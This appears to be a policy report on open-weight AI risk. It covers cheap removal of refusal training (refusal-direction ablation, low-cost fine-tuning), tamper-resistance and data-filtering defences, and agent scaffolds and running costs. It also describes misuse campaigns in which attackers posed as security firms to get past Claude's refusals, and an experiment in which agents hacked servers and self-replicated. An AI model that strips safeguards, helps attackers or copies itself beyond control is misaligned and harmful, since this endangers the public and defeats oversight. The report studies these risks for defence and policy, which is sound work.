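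This training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests without making it forget what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same underneath. An attacker therefore only has to stop the model from refusing, not teach it any chemistry.

Closed models have the same weakness, but their owners also run separate programs that check requests and answers. Someone who runs her own copy of a model can leave those programs out.

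Researchers have found part of the mechanism behind refusals. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in this space that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

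A small edit to the weights also made the change permanent, without any further training. After the edit, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters complied with 78% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 8.5%. After the same edit, the largest Llama 2 model complied with 4% in its default configuration but 63% in another, and whoever runs the model chooses the configuration.

Later work has complicated this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests and of requests too vague to answer. It finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions but share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models recognise harm and refuse through separate mechanisms, so a model may still recognise a request as harmful after an attacker has suppressed its refusal.

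### What removal costs

The first widely discussed cost of removing safety training was for a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model through its service, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did so with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, none explicitly harmful, had a similar effect, so OpenAI could not have prevented this just by screening customers' data for harmful content.

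Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor teenagers could therefore damage the model's safeguards without noticing.

OpenAI could shut down an altered copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo because the copy ran on OpenAI's machines. Meta had no such control over Llama 2, which others could run on their own machines. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of the largest version to about 1% on two tests, using a single chip and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The model kept its general abilities, as measured by two other tests.

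A year later the cost had fallen by a factor of about 80. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for less than $0.50, or at no cost on a free computing service. It estimates that the job took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model, so only one person has to do the work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A hobbyist who finds one of those models good enough needs no money or skill to remove the safeguards.

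These dollar figures come from models with at most 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times larger and doesn't fit on a single chip. But even if removing its refusals cost a hundred times as much as for Llama 3 70B, it would cost less than $250. Getting such a large model to train across many chips would probably be harder than paying for it.

### What developers test before release

A developer that expects people to remove its model's safeguards can remove them itself before release and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters that it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests.

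They then estimated what a much richer attacker could do if it had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss further in biology and another in hacking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and neither it nor o3 completed any attack on a simulated network without hints.

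OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" risk level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little danger and went ahead.

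Comparing each release with the models already available can miss a gradual increase in risk. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each will pass, even though the series can eventually cross a dangerous threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. Their hacking results are also out of date, as Lee's Firefox test of a 2026 open-weight model showed.

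Few developers publish anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation, as of October 2025, of ten popular model families released that year. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after malicious training, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it.

Insiders at an AI developer may not need to remove safety training if they can run a model that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI keeps one such model for testing, a "helpful-only" version of o3, which Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss.

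### Training models to resist tampering

Enough further training will undo any model's refusals, so developers can only try to increase how much training an attacker needs. Researchers usually measure this resistance in training steps, each of which is one small update to the model's weights.

One approach rehearses the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and then adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. If θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack, the developer minimises

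loss = L(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

L is low when the released model is useful and refuses harmful requests. R is high when the simulated attack succeeds, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to preventing that. Some methods count an attack as successful when the model stops refusing, so training aims to make the refusals survive the attack. Others try to make the model self-destruct, so that an attacker who removes the refusals is left with a model that can't do much of anything.

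Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them, while ordinary safety training can fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined fifteen defences and found that each is designed for a limited attacker, such as one who trains the model for only a few steps. But the developer has to settle on a defence before release, and the attacker can then train for as long as it takes to overcome it.

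To test this, they built six of the defences into four small open-weight models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. They kept the attack deliberately simple, training each model three times over on the same 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the highest speed, the six defended models ended up almost exactly as harmful as an undefended one.

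One of the defences kept one model's harmfulness low throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it became less capable, which is a poor result for an attacker who wants a useful assistant. But nobody in this experiment tailored the attack to the defence, as a determined attacker would.

Two well-known defences, TAR and RepNoise, had already proved brittle. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier tests in which changing details such as the random seed was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Defences are also hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

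### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't provide information it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material about dangerous biology removed. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

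The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but far worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to evaluate each possible answer without being shown the others, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the missing material, and they still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly broke a rival safeguard but made no difference to the filtered models.

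The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think the attacker's main expense would be the training data. The collection they used, with its accompanying tests, cost its creators more than $200,000, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

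This would be an obstacle for a hobbyist, but much less of one for a state. The protection also ends once somebody pays for the data and publishes the retrained model, because everyone else can then download it.

The filtered models could also still answer dangerous questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics prevented this, but none of the models resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

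That matters for agents, since a scaffold with a search tool keeps supplying the model with text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because experts search better than novices, and an agent that could search like an expert might help a novice a good deal. Casper and colleagues suspect that models without expert knowledge would also search less well, but they know of no direct test on large models.

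Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Half of that data may have been enough for the model to learn from. Larger models might also need stricter filtering if they learn more from each document, but nobody yet knows whether they do. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, weak by current standards, and tested mostly with multiple-choice questions.

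### Why agency is harder to remove than biology

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous part is specific knowledge found in a small share of documents, and few customers will need it. It works less well on general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

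Agency is probably even harder to filter out of training data, because a model can learn to plan, write code and recover from mistakes from almost anything people have written about getting things done. Developers then train these skills further because customers pay for them. Removing these skills would make the model safer only by making it useless.

Hacking falls in between, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues list it among the abilities for which it is still unclear how much filtering helps.

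OpenAI's tests suggest that hacking ability depends more on general skills than on forbidden knowledge. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals didn't improve its results. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools or abandoning a good approach too early. A developer who fixes those problems in an agent for accounting or travel booking also makes it better at hacking.

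Safety training may not be an obstacle for someone who wants a general agent. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and "make my savings grow as much as you can" doesn't sound harmful. A developer could also train a model to refuse open-ended goals, but that refusal would be as easy to remove as any other, and plenty of legitimate work, such as running a shop, is open-ended.

Filtering training data could still make those agents less dangerous. It works best on knowledge of pathogens, where other people having a better model offers the least protection. But it has to happen before training, so it can't change a model that people have already downloaded, and once one capable unfiltered model is released, anyone can use that instead. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten model families and found mention of selecting training data for safety in six, in some cases only for the later stages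 of training. There was no mention of it in the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 or Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

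## What else does it take to turn a model into a working agent?

A builder whose model no longer refuses anything still needs a scaffold, tools for the scaffold to operate, and enough money to keep the model running. The scaffold was once the hard part, but it is now usually free.

### The agent loop

At the centre of every scaffold is a short loop:

```
record = [goal]
repeat up to max_steps times:
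    reply = model(record)               # choose the next step
    if reply is "finished": stop
    result = run_tool(reply.action)     # search, send an email, run a program
    record = record + [reply, result]
    if record is nearly full:
        notes = model("summarise this", record)
        save(notes)
        record = [goal, notes]
```

For the tenant in Lisbon, the goal is "get my deposit back". On the first pass, the model might output a request to translate the landlord's letter. On the second, it reads the goal, its earlier reply and the translation, and outputs a request to look up the tenancy rules. The model keeps nothing in memory between passes, so the record is its only source of information about the dispute. A dispute that lasts for weeks would produce more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold occasionally has the model condense the record into notes and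 continues from those.

The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or the program reaches its step limit. With a narrow goal and a low step limit, the program is close to a bounded service. Removing the limit and changing the goal to "make my savings grow" turns it into an open-ended agent.

A usable agent also needs code to operate each tool, recover from errors and ask the owner's permission before risky steps, and writing that code used to be most of the work.

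### How scaffolds became free

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as searching Wikipedia. The following March, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. It became famous within weeks but completed few real tasks, because GPT-4 tended to lose track of the plan or repeat the same step.

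Connecting agents to tools was another obstacle, because each agent program needed its own connector for each tool. Ten programs and a thousand tools would need 10,000 connectors. If everyone follows one standard, each program and each tool implements it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A year later, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The number of builders is far smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems download the same kits repeatedly.

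Anthropic then gave MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* describes official software development kits for all major programming languages and a public registry where builders can find tools.

The newest free programs already include the loop, the memory and many of the tools. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as a weekend project. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. It can change files, run commands, browse the web and manage a calendar, according to *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois*. HotNews.ro's *Ce este OpenClaw, numele care stârnește entuziasm și temeri* notes that users pay only for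 the model.

Adela (2026) reported in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* that OpenClaw collected more than 199,000 stars in ten weeks and drew two million visitors to its website in one week. Stars are bookmarks that users give to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenClaw later passed 250,000 stars, overtaking React, a popular web toolkit that took ten years to reach 200,000. But people can buy stars, agents can generate them, and some users claimed that OpenClaw starred itself during installation. In early 2026, HotNews.ro reported that it was unclear how many people actually used the program and that installing it could be difficult for people without technical experience.

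Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The program's licence lets anyone copy and change it, so neither he nor OpenAI could withdraw it from public use.

Coding agents have better usage data, though it is still rough. Amplifying, which tracks their downloads, recorded about 13 million downloads a week of Anthropic's Claude Code from one public software library in spring 2026. Weekly downloads from that library fell to about 8 million after Anthropic began recommending other ways to install the program.

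### Why builders need less skill

In 2023 a builder had to compensate for the model's weaknesses and might write separate prompts for planning, add a database for memory, and include code to repair badly formed commands. GPT-4 could originally accept only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the scaffold constantly had to leave out some of the material. GLM-5.3 can accept a million. The British digital bank Revolut limits it to about 256,000 because its programmers don't need more, according to *Британская финтех-компания Revolut сократила затраты на ИИ-кодинг в 10 раз* (2026).

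Developers now also train models to use tools and work through long tasks, so scaffolds can be simpler. In 2024 a team at Princeton built SWE-agent, a scaffold with specially designed commands for viewing and editing code. A year later the team released a version whose core is about 100 lines long and gives the model only an ordinary command line.

Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, suggests how much this training can add. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but went through much more post-training, on a wider range of tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of jobs done through a command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Z.ai measured these scores itself. If they are roughly right, someone whose agent ran on GLM-5.2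 could improve it a lot by downloading GLM-5.3.

A good scaffold still matters for difficult, specialised work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes using AI to find and fix an unprecedented number of security bugs in Firefox. A few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports sent to open-source projects were worthless. Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own improved methods of steering them, combining them and filtering out false alarms. Both changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the foundation that now looks after MCP, likewise warns in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that the best open-weight model doesn't necessarily make the best agent.

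This advantage may not last long. A scaffold is a small amount of text, and once someone publishes a good one, everybody else can use it.

### What one agent costs to run

Suppose an agent runs nonstop for 30 days, or 720 hours, and writes at about 200 tokens a second, the speed of Revolut's system. If it spends a quarter of its time writing and the rest waiting for tools and web pages, it writes 180,000 tokens an hour. If that output makes up 4% of all the tokens it reads and writes, about the share in the earlier Kimi K3 example, it processes 4.5 million tokens an hour, or 3.24 billion over the month.

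The average prices below come from dividing AISI's cost estimates for its long simulated attacks by the attacks' budget of 100 million tokens. They are low, probably because of the discount on repeated text.

| Model | Average price per million tokens | Monthly bill for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $0.85 | $2,750 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, rented) | $0.46 | $1,490 |
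| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight, rented) | $0.012 | $39 |

An agent that works one hour in ten would cost a tenth as much. The GLM figure is close to a reported price for a related model, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which eight hours of that model's work cost $20.40. Running continuously at that rate would cost about $1,840 a month.

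The closed-model figure may be too low. GLM-5.1 cost Revolut $0.30 per million tokens, about a tenth of what commercial alternatives charged, which implies a closed-model price of around $3. At that price the same agent would cost $9,700 a month. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* reports that some Revolut engineers had been spending between $1,000 and $10,000 a month on AI coding tools, so both estimates are plausible for heavy use.

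### Revolut's 90% saving

Revolut's roughly 2,000 engineers used to rely mainly on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In April 2026 the bank began moving them to GLM, running on 56 Nvidia B200 chips. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, said the cost of running models for coding fell by about 90% in less than a year.

The true saving is probably smaller than 90%. Digitalic cites an analysis which found that the figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. Abitbol also didn't say whether Revolut owns the chips or rents them. An estimate in CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* puts the cost of buying them at $1.7 million to $2.2 million, or roughly $850 to $1,100 per engineer. Even with the chips included, the arrangement looks cheap compared with the heaviest users' old bills.

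Running the model took skill as well as money. Abitbol warned that simply loading the weights onto the chips gives miserable performance, and his team spent several months tuning the system. Revolut also still uses closed models. GLM-5.3 can't process images, so the bank sends those requests elsewhere. Its agent for investigating financial crime runs on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's *How Revolut raises ambition without lowering the bar* describes.

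A single builder can't expect the same discount, because Revolut's chips are cheap only when two thousand people share them. In July 2026 the hosting company Featherless offered a private copy of GLM-5.2 for a flat $7,500 a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud*). Paying by the token for one agent would cost a fifth of that, so the private copy saves money only for someone running at least six agents around the clock.

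Someone with a single chip has to accept a weaker agent. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, by the Belgian research centre imec, tested a range of models on 64 real coding tasks. A model small enough for one chip solved about a third of the tasks, while the frontier model solved nearly two-thirds (40). The largest open-weight model matched the frontier model but needed eight B200 chips.

### The price of a finished job

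A monthly bill doesn't show how much work an agent can do for the money. The Firefox test described earlier, by researchers at Epoch AI, gives a price for one kind of job, at about $1,000 for each working attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model had up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and that its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

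The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or over $16,000 for each of the six versions. It spent about the same amount on Google Chrome without success. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on, so the next version should be harder to attack.

An attacker starting from nothing would face some of those preparation costs, but only once. Someone who obtained another person's preparatory work might pay little more than the $1,000.

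### What is still scarce

Agents still fail often. Even the frontier model in imec's test left 24 of the 64 tasks unsolved. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

so a $20 attempt that works one time in three costs $60 per success. This assumes that the builder can recognise a failure and that trying again gives the agent a fresh chance. A programmer can often run tests to see whether the code works. The tenant in Lisbon has no such test for a letter to her landlord, and she can't unsend a bad one.

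The scarce resource is therefore often a person who can check the agent's work. Mozilla observes that prompting a model to find a "problem" in code is cheap and easy, while dealing with a plausible but wrong report is slow and expensive. Revolut lets its agents run only approved commands and keeps a human in charge. A fraudster needs much less checking, because he loses little if an agent sends ten thousand messages and nearly all of them fail.

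Running many copies takes a lot of hardware. GLM needs about 380 GB of memory for the model itself, plus an estimated 6 to 26 GB for each user, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 GB, enough for roughly 40 to 176 agents at once if each needs as much memory as a user. The company with 20,000 agents in the invented country would need between 114 and 500 such servers. The chips alone would cost between $28 million and $157 million at the prices estimated for Revolut. Software can reduce the memory needed, and Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing both the weights and the stored text to fit more requests onto each machine. For now, a hobbyist can afford to run one good agent but not thousands.

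An agent also needs accounts and money, either its own or somebody else's. OpenClaw can send email and go shopping because its owner has given it access to their accounts. An agent without a cooperative owner would have to open accounts itself, and banks and phone companies often ask for proof of identity. It could steal or buy accounts instead, but that adds cost and gives others a chance to notice.

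The last scarce requirement is permission to use the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even paying customers can lose access. Digitalic reports that a US government decision in June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks, stopping work for those who depended on them.

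Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 in this way, giving access only to selected security partners under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After two weeks of safety evaluation, it published the weights, so anyone could use the model without its permission.

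## Which states, firms, hobbyists and insiders can build an agent today?

Anyone with a computer, a bank card and some patience can now build a general agent, because the scaffold is free and the model can cost only a few dollars a day. It is harder to build a dangerous agent, meaning here one that can seriously harm people who take ordinary precautions, for example by breaking into a competently run company. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of builder could do in late 2026.

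| Builder | Usual route | Budget | Capability reached | Lag behind the best public models | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Train a model | Probably over $100 million per model | Dangerous agents | None for the leaders, about six months for the best Chinese developers | Chips |
| States | Rent, download, or rely on a national developer | From a rented account to billions of dollars | Dangerous agents, already used for spying | None if renting | Chips for training, bans for renters |
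| Other firms | Download or rent | From a few hundred dollars a month to millions for their own chips | Useful agents; dangerous ones if they employ specialists | None if renting, roughly three to seven months if downloading | Staff who can make an agent reliable |
| Hobbyists and criminals | Rent, download, or use a stolen account | About $40 to $3,000 a month for one agent running nonstop | Useful agents for many people, dangerous ones for a few | None if renting, about a year on a home computer | Skill and motive |
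| Insiders | Use the employer's model | Almost nothing | Potentially the most dangerous agents | Ahead of the public | The employer's security |

The budget for leading developers is a guess based on GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 had cost more than $100 million to train. Renters have no lag in ordinary work, but they lag in hacking because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their strongest models for it.

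### States and the developers they rely on

Few countries have a developer that can train a model near the frontier. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* counts six major developers of competitive open-weight models across three countries, including Google and OpenAI in the United States, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Most measurements of how far open models lag behind the frontier are of Chinese models, so they provide little evidence of how close Mistral is.

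China's developers depend heavily on foreign chips. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but rent most of them abroad, which US rules allow. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

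AI Central reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes this claim to Reuters. If the claim is true, China could train competitive models without American hardware.

The claim may come from confusing running a model on Huawei's chips with training it on them. Z.ai's model card, also called *GLM-5*, points to a guide for running the finished model on Huawei's chips, and SemiAnalysis lists seven Chinese makes of chip that Z.ai says it supports. But a company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's, so support for Huawei's chips is weak evidence that Z.ai used them for training.

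Most states will never train such a model, but they can still use one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group whose targets and methods match Russian state espionage. The group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected one of the group's tools, its agents rebuilt the tool until the software no longer detected it. None of the developers AI Central names is Russian, yet people apparently working for Russia ran dangerous agents on an American model.

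### Firms that adapt somebody else's model

Anysphere and Revolut both built on Chinese weights, and many other developers also use open models. *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a survey of 1,410 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. Of those adding AI features to their products, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, so many used both.

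A firm that rents a model can build a better agent than the model's owner, at least for a while. In May 2026, an independent scaffold running an Anthropic model beat Anthropic's Claude Code by 21.8 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Eight weeks later, according to Ramakrishnan, the large developers had adopted the same techniques and the top agents were only about three points apart.

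Few ordinary firms have reason to build a dangerous agent, but some could build one. Epoch AI spent only a little over $100,000 on its Firefox attacks, and a company with good security engineers could presumably do the same.

### Attacks that ran on rented models

The first large hacking campaign known to have run mostly on AI needed only a rented model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

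GTG-1002 used Claude instead of training its own model, and relied mostly on free security-testing tools, which it connected to Claude through MCP. The group's members pretended to work for cybersecurity firms to get past Claude's refusals. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as going from scouting a network to breaking into it.

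Renting also had drawbacks for the group. Anthropic noticed the activity, spent ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally run, so its success is weak evidence of what a hobbyist could do. Better evidence comes from spring 2026, when a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to attack political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked. The activist then built a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paying customer's account,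 so the activist paid nothing for the model.

Anthropic found that a group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, had done something similar, targeting roughly fifty organisations. The group's agents also searched for unknown security flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company, so the group had some security experience.

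These hacking campaigns used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so builders reached the dangerous level without the best model available. Anthropic's reports cover only the customers it catches, so someone running GLM-5.3 on private machines would not appear in them.

### What insiders can take

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without monitoring and could probably remove its refusals as cheaply as those of an open-weight model. Renting the chips for a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $720 a day.

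*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting model weights. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations.

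Most known insider cases concern know-how, which is useful mainly to a state or company that wants to train its own models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files over about a year while working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China.

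A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The judge later threw out the economic espionage counts for lack of evidence but upheld the seven trade-secret convictions. In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

Other cases are still allegations. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI sued a former researcher in August 2025, alleging he had admitted in writing that he stole secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. An indictment published by Courthouse News (2026) accuses several people of sharing trade secrets about processor security, some of which they allegedly opened while working for a competitor.

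In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room (Atkins, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no sign that he improperly accessed or transferred weights, source code or customer information (PJ Media, *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device*, 2026). Investigators had not established whether the device recorded anything useful or whether anyone else was involved.

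An insider can also give other people access to a model without stealing it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. By contrast, Anthropic said that a Russian-speaking criminal gang tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model from outside and failed every time.

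Model weights have leaked through a customer at least once. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers released a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, the company's chief executive confirmed. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 described here involves a confirmed theft of frontier weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

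The greater risk may come from employees who are already allowed to use the strongest models, though none of these cases involves an employee secretly running a dangerous agent on an employer's machines. Insiders therefore belong at the dangerous level because of their access, without the record of past actions that puts states and criminals there.

### Agents that set up other agents

Agents can also start other agents. In the Changsha group's operation, a lead agent divided jobs among many helper agents that ran in parallel. Such helpers increase the number of running agents but not the number of builders, because the people in charge can still shut them all down.

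An agent that installs a copy of itself on somebody else's machine is much harder to stop. If the copy has its own weights and can make further copies, it could keep running after the police arrest the person who released the original.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they tested whether agents running on current models could break into deliberately insecure servers and install a working copy of a model.

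Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre chip costing $1 to $2 an hour, succeeded in 16 (33%) of the 48 attempts in which it didn't refuse. A larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which is nine months older. The Claude models could not copy their own weights, which stay on Anthropic's machines, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead.

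The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Spreading this way was much less reliable in repeated tests on simulated networks, where the larger Qwen model succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, and ignoring refusals, its chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand.

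Whether such copies would multiply depends on how many new ones each makes on average:

R = n × p

where n is the number of suitable machines that a copy gets to attack before somebody shuts it down, and p is its chance of success on each. The population tends to grow if R is above 1. With p at 33%, each copy would need to find at least four such machines, and with p at 6% it would need 17.

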